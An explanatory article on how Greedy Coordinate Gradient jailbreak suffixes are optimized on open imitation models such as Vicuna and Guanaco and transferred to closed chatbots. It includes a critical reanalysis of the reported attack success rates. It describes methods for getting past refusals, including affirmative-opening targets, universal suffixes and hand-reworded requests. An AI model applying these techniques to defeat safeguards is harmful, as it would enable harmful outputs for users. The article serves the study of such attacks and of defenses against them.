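# Jailbreaks optimized on imitation language models and transferred to proprietary chatbots

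## What is an imitation model, and why would it help attack a closed chatbot?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, mostly by trial and error. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that finds them automatically. The program ran on open models, which anyone can download, and produced adversarial suffixes, short strings of text that made the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse when added to the end of those requests. Surprisingly, the same suffixes often worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, even though the program had never had access to their inner workings.

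One of the open models was Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations. The suffixes worked much better against OpenAI's GPT models than against some competitors' models, and Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training might be the reason. That is a natural guess, but how good it is depends on what a model learns from another model's text.

### Weights, gradients and refusals

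A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The computation depends on numbers called the model's weights. Vicuna came in versions with about seven billion and thirteen billion weights.

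Training sets a model's weights using gradients. Suppose the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next in some training text. The gradient lists, for each weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise that probability. Training moves every weight a small step along the gradient, then repeats the process on more text. The suffix search instead holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, to estimate which changes to a prompt would make a chosen response more likely.

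Most of a chatbot's training consists of predicting ordinary text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) outlines the usual method. People write examples of good responses, and the model learns to reproduce them. People also rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This ranking stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one kind of preference optimization, which is training on comparisons between responses.

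Refusals come mainly from fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model examples of declining harmful requests or ranks refusals above answers. Zou and colleagues describe this training as an after-the-fact repair to a model that can already generate harmful content. The information needed for an answer generally stays in the weights, so a jailbreak only has to keep the model from starting a refusal.

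An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Someone who has the weights can compute gradients and the exact probability of any response, and can test thousands of candidate prompts, limited only by computing time. Someone with only a chat interface can send text and read the replies. They don't even know the full input, because the provider adds its own instructions to the user's words before the model receives them. Since a closed model's gradients are unavailable, an attacker who wants to use gradients has to compute them on a different model and hope that the resulting prompt also works on the closed one.

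### The substitute

That workaround is older than chatbots. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. The same altered image often fooled other networks that had a different design or were trained on different images. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned this into a practical attack. They sent inputs to a classifier they could not look inside, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute on those pairs. They used the substitute's weights to compute adversarial images, which they then sent to the original classifier.

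In 2020, Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song trained imitations of commercial translation services on the services' own output. Inputs they designed to fool the imitations also caused errors in the original services.

Such a stand-in is now called a surrogate model, and an attack transfers when it succeeds on a model it was not optimized on. In the 2016 procedure, the attacker had to build the surrogate, which took considerable work. By the summer of 2023, an attacker targeting ChatGPT could skip that step, because several university groups had already trained open models on OpenAI's outputs and published them for reasons unrelated to attacks.

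### Alpaca, Koala and Vicuna

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) gives the standard account of what these groups were doing, which is called model imitation. An imitator collects a proprietary model's outputs and fine-tunes an open model on them. The older term is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In classical distillation, though, the trainer usually owns the teacher, so they know its design and training data and can train the student on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. An imitator of ChatGPT had only the text it produced.

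Alpaca, released in March 2023, was the earliest of the three. Its base was LLaMA 7B, the seven-billion-weight version of a model family from Meta. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and prompted an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write more like them. This produced 52,000 instructions and responses for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours and cost under $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Because Alpaca imitates text-davinci-003 rather than ChatGPT, its answers are typically shorter than ChatGPT's.

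Vicuna, built by a group of university researchers called LMSYS, followed on 30 March. According to its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), the group also started from LLaMA and fine-tuned it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The group filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality samples. It computed the training loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned to produce ChatGPT's turns and not the users'. Training the thirteen-billion-weight version cost around $300. GPT-4 judged answers to 80 test questions and gave Vicuna a total score equal to 92% of ChatGPT's, in what LMSYS called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

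Koala, from Berkeley, was trained on a broader mixture of data. *Koala* (2023), published on the site AIhub, describes a collection of around 60,000 ShareGPT dialogues before removing duplicates, plus public datasets of question answering and human feedback. Koala is also built on LLaMA, and its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, offers its weights as differences from the LLaMA base.

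LMSYS did not say which versions of ChatGPT produced the conversations used to train Vicuna, and it announced no plan to release the dataset, so outsiders can't readily check. Most of the conversations probably came from GPT-3.5, because everything in the first Vicuna's training set is older than 30 March 2023 and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only about two weeks before that. OpenAI kept changing the models it served under the ChatGPT name, so a weakness Vicuna inherited from one version might not exist in the next. LMSYS also changed Vicuna, moving it to Meta's newer Llama 2 with version 1.5 in August 2023, according to the release notes that CERN mirrors. The suffix attack came out in July, before that change.

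OpenAI's terms of use for text-davinci-003 barred customers from using it to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research.

### Guanaco

Zou and colleagues also optimized some of their suffixes on Guanaco, which is useful because it has the same ancestor as Vicuna but its training data was supposed to contain no ChatGPT output. Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, made Guanaco by fine-tuning LLaMA on OASST1, a dataset that Kilcher and colleagues gathered from more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's. From 161,443 messages in 35 languages, Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation, which left 9,209 training examples. They used no reinforcement learning.

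*QLoRA* describes Guanaco as the only top model in its comparison not trained on proprietary data, because the rules for OASST1 forbade the use of GPT models. Kilcher and colleagues, who ran the OASST1 collection, told volunteers not to paste in ChatGPT's text. They banned those they caught, deleted their contributions, and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but they concede that these measures could not have caught everything. One of the sample answers in *QLoRA*, to a question about the time of day, begins "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model", a phrase familiar to people who used ChatGPT in 2023.

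I think that phrase is weak evidence, because the volunteers' guidelines asked them to remind users, on risky topics, that the assistant was a language model, so a person could have written it. The safest description is that Guanaco's data contain little ChatGPT text, though the exact amount is unknown.

Guanaco also differs from Vicuna in how refusals entered its training data, OASST1. Under the OASST1 guidelines, volunteers playing the user were not to attempt jailbreaks or make requests that the assistant could only refuse. The assistant was supposed to warn and explain where it could, and to deny requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. Flat refusals were therefore probably scarce in the data. Guanaco does refuse, but erratically. Dettmers and colleagues show it declining to reverse the words of a harmless sentence. Comparing Vicuna and Guanaco as surrogates thus holds the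 base model fixed, but varies both how refusals entered the training data and whether ChatGPT wrote them.

### What imitation copies

A surrogate is useful only if it resembles the target in the way the attack exploits. Gudibande and colleagues measured this resemblance for models very similar to Vicuna. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations after cleaning, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on varying amounts of this data, up to 150 million tokens.

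Crowd workers who compared answers without knowing their source rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the researchers found no improvement on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights scored 20 before any imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Using a larger base model improved results, but adding more imitation data did not help on any benchmark they tried.

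The improvement was in the style of the answers. The researchers measured this by comparing each model's response with ChatGPT's response to the same prompt. They also sampled a second ChatGPT response to see how closely ChatGPT matched itself.

| | LLaMA, no imitation | After 150M tokens of imitation | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
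| Ends up with a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, an imitation model's responses are nearly as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's own responses are to each other. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning transfers style but leaves the base model's knowledge roughly unchanged.

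Their experiments succeeded in copying ability only once, on a narrow task. When they trained the same LLaMA on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the format of Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27. A specific behavior seems to be much easier to copy than general competence, if the training data contain enough examples of it.

Gudibande and colleagues argue that their imitation models also learned refusal, a fairly specific behavior, from ChatGPT. They gave the models RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, and scored the outputs with an automatic toxicity detector. Toxicity fell as the amount of imitation data rose, which they attribute to the models having learned to abstain as ChatGPT does.

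That may well be right, but a toxicity score is only indirect evidence for it. A model can become less offensive by being more polite, without refusing any requests, and the published result is an average score, not a count of refusals. It also covers their own models, not Vicuna, and LMSYS warned that it had not done enough to guarantee Vicuna's safety. The announcement describes no separate refusal training, so Vicuna most likely learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals in the ShareGPT conversations.

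These strengths and weaknesses suit an attacker, because a suffix has to defeat the target's refusal, and the surrogate's factual errors hardly matter for that. If Vicuna refuses roughly the same requests as ChatGPT, in ChatGPT's words, it provides refusal behavior to optimize against, which plain LLaMA doesn't.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that models with similar outputs also have similar internal mechanisms. Two models can produce the same refusal through different computations, and a suffix that disrupts one may not affect the other. Gudibande and colleagues compared outputs, so their results cannot show whether the imitation model shares ChatGPT's vulnerabilities.

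## How does gradient search find a suffix that makes an open model comply?

Zou and colleagues' search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), changes a suffix one token at a time to reduce the loss, which measures how unlikely the open model is to respond the way the attacker wants. The attacker therefore has to decide in advance what the response should look like.

### Why the objective is an opening

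Zou and colleagues' objective specified only the start of the response, a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. For "Write a poem about rain", the opening would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". They did not use a complete answer as the target because most requests have many acceptable answers, and the model may be much more likely to give one that the attacker did not write down. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many.

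The opening repeats the request to rule out suffixes that make the model agree to something else. If the opening were just "Sure", a suffix such as "forget the request and tell a joke instead" could score well, because the model would begin with "Sure" and then tell the joke.

Write x for the model's whole input, which includes the request, the suffix and the chat software's own text. Write t₁, …, t_H for the tokens of the chosen opening. The probability of the opening is a product:

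p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 for an opening with a probability of 1%, 0.7 at 50%, and 0 at 100%. The search changes only the suffix tokens in x to make L(x) as small as possible.

A few agreeable words often lead to a full answer because every token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, and text that begins by agreeing to do something usually goes on to do it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much refusals depend on their first words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot from Meta, began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base model's responses to begin "I apologize,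 but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%.

They also ran the reverse experiment, forcing safety-trained models to start with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more of these tokens, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. The chat models' next-token probabilities on harmful answers differed most from those of their base models at the first few tokens.

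Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, so a model rarely sees a response that starts to comply and then stops. Preference optimization doesn't correct this, because a model that already refuses from the first word almost never produces the bad openings that training would penalize. Their evidence comes from Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Vicuna learned from whole ChatGPT replies, which probably also included few that started to comply and then stopped. Papers on defenses still start from the same premise, including *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026), which both cite Qi.

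### Why text is hard to optimize

An attacker can change a suffix only by replacing whole tokens. Tokens have no intermediate values, so the attacker can't shift them slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, as one can with pixels when attacking an image classifier. Because vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, even a ten-token suffix has hundreds of thousands of possible single-token replacements, and testing each one means running the model again.

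One way around the problem is to optimize embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. Embeddings can change by small amounts, and Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to build an attack this way. But the optimized embeddings usually correspond to no actual tokens, and a public chatbot accepts only text. They also tested PEZ and GBDA, two earlier methods that search a continuous space and convert the result back into tokens, but neither got Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce a single exact target string.

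GCG keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to find candidate replacements. The technique comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which looked for typos that would fool a news classifier. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved a story about Soweto from the World category to Science and Technology.

The method represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the model's embedding table gives the current token's embedding. Unlike a table lookup, this multiplication has a gradient, so software can calculate g_b, the rate at which the loss would change if token b's entry grew. Replacing the current token a with b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in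 the loss is g_b − g_a. At any one position, g_a is the same for every replacement, so ranking tokens by g_b alone gives the same order. One run of the model and one gradient calculation produce these estimates for every token at every position.

The estimates assume that the loss changes along a straight line, which is most accurate for small changes. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that this is a weakness in GCG, because replacing a whole token is a large change. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured the error when GCG was used for a harmless task, finding text that strongly activates chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B. Among the replacements that GCG shortlisted, the highly ranked ones were not much more likely to help than the others, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the ranking contains some information. Jailbreaks use a different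 loss, so the estimates may be more or less accurate for them.

*HotFlip* relied on the estimates to choose its changes. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added an exact check. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for one position, then runs the model on each one and keeps the best. Shin and colleagues wanted to find out what language models had already learned, so they searched for words that, placed after a film review, would get a model to classify the review as positive or negative without fine-tuning. Their best result was 91% accuracy on a standard test.

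### One step of GCG

At each step of GCG, the program computes the gradient at every position in the current suffix and uses it to list the most promising replacement tokens for each position. It then randomly samples replacements from all the lists together. Each replacement produces a candidate suffix that differs from the current one by a single token. The program runs the model on each candidate to get its true loss, keeps the one with the lowest loss as the new suffix, and repeats the process.

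*AutoPrompt* works almost the same way, except that it picks one position first and tests replacements only there. GCG compares replacements at different positions and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues call this difference seemingly minor, and they were surprised by how much it helped when both methods tested the same number of candidates.

Suppose a model refuses to write poems, and someone asks it for a poem about rain. The suffix has three tokens, each of which can be "apple", "blue", "chair" or "door", and it starts as "apple apple apple". To keep the arithmetic short, the chosen opening is just "Sure here". The model gives "Sure" a probability of 2% and "here" a probability of 50% after "Sure", so the opening has a probability of 1% and a loss of 4.6.

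There are nine ways to change one word. The program shortlists two replacements at each of the three positions and draws four of those six to test.

| Candidate suffix | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss after running the model |
|---|---|---|
| apple blue apple | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| door apple apple | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| apple apple chair | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| apple chair apple | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The gradient points to "apple blue apple", but that suffix is worse than the original. GCG picks "apple apple chair", which raises the probability of the opening "Sure here" from 1% to 5%. A program that changed only the middle position would have found no candidate here with a loss below 4.5. If later steps brought the loss down to 0.2, the model would begin with "Sure here" about 82% of the time and would then probably write the poem.

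This procedure doesn't require the suffix to make sense. Real GCG suffixes are mostly gibberish, although Zou and colleagues noticed fragments that read like instructions to begin the response with the desired word.

### Several requests and several models

A suffix found this way may work on only one request. To find what Zou and colleagues call a universal suffix, the program attaches the same suffix to several requests, each with its own target opening, and adds up the losses. It also adds up the gradients, so the shortlist favors tokens that look useful across the whole set.

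Suppose the poem-refusing model also gets a request for a limerick about a cat. Suffix A has a loss of 0.1 on the rain poem and 5.0 on the limerick, while suffix B has losses of 1.2 and 1.4. The totals are 5.1 for A and 2.6 for B, so the search selects B, even though A is nearly perfect for the rain poem. Adding negative logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, and one very small probability makes the product small. A suffix that exploits the wording of one request therefore scores badly unless it also helps with the others.

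*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GCG suffixes on a later version of Vicuna-7B. The share of requests outside the search on which a suffix worked rose from 44.0% when it was optimized on a single request to 96.4% when it was optimized on 25.

Zou and colleagues' version of the search starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with the full set of requests.

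The same sum can include losses from several models, which penalizes a suffix that depends on a quirk of one of them. The models' gradients can be added entry by entry only if the models share a tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, because otherwise the same entry can stand for different text in each model. Vicuna models of different sizes share a tokenizer, as does Guanaco, which has the same base model. Choosing surrogates from one family is therefore convenient, but related models may share quirks that a closed chatbot lacks. A low total loss is evidence about the models in the sum, and Zou and colleagues saw signs that a long search could overfit the suffix to those models and make transfer worse.

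### Results on the models optimized against

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test the method. One part contains 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens each, that the model has to reproduce exactly. The other contains 500 harmful requests, which they call behaviors, and counts any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. They used subsets of both to compare GCG with *AutoPrompt*, giving each method the same number of steps and candidates.

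| Attack success rate | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Separate suffix for each request | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| Same suffix, on 100 held-out requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

The exact strings give the clearest comparison of the two searches because checking for a match requires no judge. GCG is far better at producing them on both models. But the better search hardly matters for getting Vicuna to comply with requests, since *AutoPrompt* also reaches 98% on the held-out ones. The universal suffix depends heavily on the better search only on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

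Vicuna was easy to attack. It had learned only from examples, whereas Meta had also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with RLHF. That difference could explain why Llama-2 was harder to attack, but the two models differ in many other ways that this experiment doesn't control for. Guanaco was even easier to attack than Vicuna. Zhu and colleagues found that Guanaco-7B complied with 28% of their held-out requests without any suffix, compared with 4% for Vicuna-7B.

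Surprisingly, suffixes made for individual requests worked 56% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while a single suffix shared by 25 requests worked on 88% of them. Zou and colleagues do not explain this. Luck may have played a part, because the 56% comes from 100 separate searches and the 88% comes from one suffix. In the feature experiments by Cardoso and colleagues, GCG runs that started from the same text often produced quite different results.

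The success rates on requests are also probably somewhat too high. Zou and colleagues write that deciding whether a model complied may take human judgment, but later researchers describe Zou and colleagues' scoring as a search for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces the list, which includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". An off-topic response without these phrases counts as a success. Zhu and colleagues labeled 600 responses from three models by hand and found that phrase matching overstated success by about 10% on Vicuna-7B. Even with an error of that size, GCG would still be highly effective on Vicuna.

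### Readable prompts

In October 2023, two groups published methods for producing readable jailbreaks. Both groups named their method AutoDAN, after a handwritten jailbreak called "Do Anything Now". The version by Zhu and colleagues uses gradients. It writes a suffix from left to right, choosing each token both to make the affirmative opening more likely and to read naturally after the preceding text. Its suffixes read like ordinary prose and worked on 88.0% of held-out requests on Vicuna-7B, compared with 96.4% for GCG. The version by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. It starts from a jailbreak that people wrote, has a language model produce variations, and repeatedly recombines the ones with the lowest loss. With a separate prompt for each request, it succeeded on 60.8% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 45.4% for GCG, and roughly tied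 with GCG on Vicuna-7B, judged by whether the responses contained refusal phrases. It uses the same loss as GCG, so it still needs access to the model's probability for a chosen opening.

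## What did the 2023 transfer experiment measure and find?

Zou and colleagues optimized three suffixes on open models and tested them on five commercial models whose weights they did not have. In the best-known result, the attack worked on 86.6% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5. This ensemble rate counts a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked on it. A single suffix optimized only on Vicuna worked on 34.3% of requests.

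### The suffixes and the test

Zou and colleagues produced the three suffixes in separate runs of the search, all using the same 25 requests. Two runs used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The third run added Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, so the search summed losses from four models. From each run they kept the suffix with the lowest total loss on the open models, so the commercial models' responses did not affect the choice.

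They then attached the suffixes to 388 harmful requests that the search had not used. As in the tests on open models, any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. The answer did not have to be correct, because models differ in what they know, and a model that gives wrong instructions has still failed to refuse. The success rates therefore measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much usable harmful information they gave.

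The five commercial models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, claude-instant-1 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google, which used it in its chatbot Bard. GPT-4 was a fixed snapshot from 14 March 2023, gpt-4-0314. The paper identifies GPT-3.5 only as gpt-3.5-turbo, a name OpenAI used for successive versions, so it is harder to say exactly which version was attacked. The results list claude-instant-1 as "Claude-1", but it is a smaller and cheaper model than the main Claude 1.

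The researchers set the temperature to zero for the GPT and Claude models. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should get the same response every time. For PaLM-2, they kept the default settings, which include a temperature of 0.9, because harmful responses were more likely with them. Since PaLM-2's responses varied, they collected eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of the eight complied.

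### The results

These are the attack success rates they reported, in percent:

| What the model received | Suffix optimized on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | – | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | – | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and one suffix (better of two) | Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
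| Request and one suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Request and all three suffixes joined together | Vicuna and Guanaco | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble: any of the above suffixes worked | Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The first two rows are baselines. With no attack, GPT-4 complied with 31 of the 388 requests (8.0%) and GPT-3.5 complied with seven. The second baseline adds an instruction to start the response with "Sure, here's", a trick people had already found by hand. This raised compliance slightly on the GPT models and not at all on the others.

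PaLM-2 scored zero in the baselines. If it had eight chances at each request there too, it refused about 3,100 times in a row without the suffix. Random variation in its responses can't explain the 31.7% with the suffix in the next row. The zeros also suggest that the judging rarely mistook an ordinary refusal for compliance, although gibberish may produce confused replies that are harder to judge.

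The Vicuna row reports the better result from two Vicuna suffixes, and the better suffix may not be the same in every column. Choosing it after the test makes the row look somewhat better than a typical Vicuna suffix would. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are practically tied on this row, at 133 (34.3%) and 134 (34.5%) of 388 requests.

On Claude-1, the suffix from the search that included Guanaco raised successes from 10 requests to 146. It also did better on GPT-3.5, but slightly worse on GPT-4. With 388 requests, chance in the selection of requests moves a rate near 34% by about five percentage points either way, so the jump on Claude-1 is real for these suffixes. But the comparison is between one suffix from the larger set of surrogates and the better of two from Vicuna. Three runs are too few to show how much results vary between runs of the same search, so the experiment can't separate the effect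 of adding Guanaco from luck in the search.

Joining the three suffixes into one long string raised the success rate to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but lowered it to 24.2% on GPT-4 and 14.4% on PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked the user to clarify. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model was confused rather than that it recognized a harmful request and declined it.

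### Four tries at each request

For the ensemble row, the researchers tried the three short suffixes and the joined one on each request, stopping as soon as one worked. The paper labels this row "Vicuna & Guanacos", but two of the three short suffixes came from Vicuna alone.

An ensemble rate is never lower than the rate of its best member, and it is usually higher. How much higher depends on how often the suffixes succeed on the same requests. If two suffixes each work on half of the requests, the ensemble rate is 50% when they work on the same half, 100% when they work on opposite halves, and 75% when their successes are independent.

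In that last case, where the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

where p₁ to p_k are the individual success rates. The table contains three of the four rates for GPT-4, and the missing one belongs to the weaker Vicuna suffix. Independent tries at 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% would give 1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758, or about 65%, even without the fourth. The actual ensemble rate was 46.9%, so the suffixes largely succeeded on the same requests. That is what one would expect if some requests are easier than others, and GPT-4 answered 31 of them with no suffix at all.

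On GPT-3.5, the joined suffix succeeded on 309 requests by itself, and the three short suffixes added 27 more. On Claude-2, the four suffixes produced eight successes in total.

The ensemble rate of 86.6% is a fair measure of how poorly GPT-3.5 held up against a person who had all four strings, since someone who wants an answer from a chatbot can easily try each one. But it is a poor measure of how well a single suffix transfers, and it isn't directly comparable with the baselines, which got one try on the GPT and Claude models. A closer comparison would have given the plain request four tries too, each worded differently.

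Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that mismatches like this are common in research on jailbreaks. In their view, an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and two rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable. That means specifying the kinds of request, the definition of success, the conditions of the attack and how several tries are combined into one result. They give the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger sample would not make the two rates comparable, because they measure different things.

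### Eight samples from PaLM-2

PaLM-2 generated eight responses per suffix, so its ensemble rate of 66.0% is based on up to 32 responses per request, compared with at most four for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

If every response has the same chance of complying, independently of the others, the formula above becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A small chance grows quickly:

| Chance that one response complies | At least one of 8 | At least one of 32 |
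|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |

By this formula, PaLM-2's 31.7% on the Vicuna row would correspond to a chance of just under 5% per response. But the formula assumes that all requests are equally difficult, which is almost certainly false. If a model always answers half of the requests and never answers the other half, its success rate is 50% with either one response or eight. If it instead has a 50% chance of answering any request on each try, its success rate rises from 50% with one response to 99.6% with eight.

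The published rates put bounds on the share of PaLM-2 responses that complied, without assuming that responses are independent. In the Vicuna row, at least one of eight PaLM-2 responses complied for 123 of the 388 requests. If exactly one complied each time, the share was 123 of 3,104 responses, or 4.0%. If all eight did, it was 31.7%. GPT-3.5's rate was 34.3% with one response per request, so with one try PaLM-2 may have been anywhere from about a ninth as easy to attack as GPT-3.5 to nearly as easy.

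Chouldechova and colleagues measured how temperature affects these two ways of counting, using 100 harmful prompts from a dataset called MaliciousInstruct. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate for a single response stayed mostly flat, except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more spread out. Extra tries help most on prompts that work only some of the time, so two models with the same single-response rate can have very different rates after eight responses. The 2023 experiment tested PaLM-2 at a different temperature and with a different number of responses than the other models, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

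### Figures that do not match

Several different success rates for the same experiment are in circulation, and the paper itself is the source of the confusion. Its abstract contains no percentages. In the current version, from December 2023, the rates for the two GPT models differ from one part of the paper to another:

| Part of the paper | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "up to 84%" for the two models together | "up to 84%" for the two models together |
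| Overview of results | 87.9% | 53.6% |
| Results table, ensemble row | 86.6% | 46.9% |

The reported rates are consistent for PaLM-2 (66%) and Claude-2 (2.1%), but the discussion of the table gives GPT-4's ensemble rate as "near 50%" in one place and over 50% in another.

The overview's figures date from the day the research came out, 27 July 2023. The technology news site The Register published an article that day, and a reader's comment of 31 July under Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) cites 87.9% and 53.6% from it. These rates correspond to 341 and 208 of the 388 requests, compared with 336 and 182 in the table. A second run or a second round of judging on the same test could account for the difference, but Zou and colleagues do not explain it. The table is the better source because it separates the conditions.

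A difference of five requests on GPT-3.5 hardly matters. A more serious problem is that the overview attributes its rates to suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. According to the table, the better Vicuna-only suffix reached 34.3% on GPT-3.5, and the higher rates came from an ensemble that included the Guanaco suffix. Readers who rely on the overview will think the Vicuna-only suffixes transferred far better than they did. The introduction lists three surrogate models, while the account of the experiment lists four.

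The Vicuna row shows how well suffixes optimized on an imitation of ChatGPT transfer. They succeeded 34.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, 34.5% on GPT-4, 2.6% on Claude-1, 0.0% on Claude-2 and, with eight responses per request, 31.7% on PaLM-2.

### Open models and reworded requests

The same suffixes also worked on open models outside the search. Success was close to 100% on several and clearly lower on ChatGLM-6B, a model from China. Some of these results are weak evidence of transfer. On Pythia-12B the suffixes worked nearly every time, but so did simply asking for a response that starts with "Sure, here's". Stable-Vicuna, another test model, is a version of Vicuna with further training, so it was closely related to the surrogates. It is also unclear how success was counted here. The main rate for each open model is the highest among the three suffixes according to the text, but an average according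 to the chart's caption.

The rule for choosing the suffixes may have lowered the rates on other models. Zou and colleagues ran each search for 500 steps and took the suffix with the lowest loss on the surrogates, Vicuna and Guanaco. Another suffix from the same search might have transferred better, so the rates in the table, which come from three particular suffixes, are not an upper limit on what the method could achieve.

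One of the researchers also reworded by hand the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Many of the refusals evidently depended on the wording of the request, which the automated attack left unchanged. The table does not include these extra successes.

### Claude's filter

Claude 2 resisted the suffixes almost completely. The paper does include an example, also shown in its opening illustration, of Claude 2 complying with a harmful request. In addition to using a suffix, the researchers led the model through a short exchange they had designed by hand before making the request. The example shows that a person could get past Claude 2's refusals with the suffix's help, but this was not automatic transfer.

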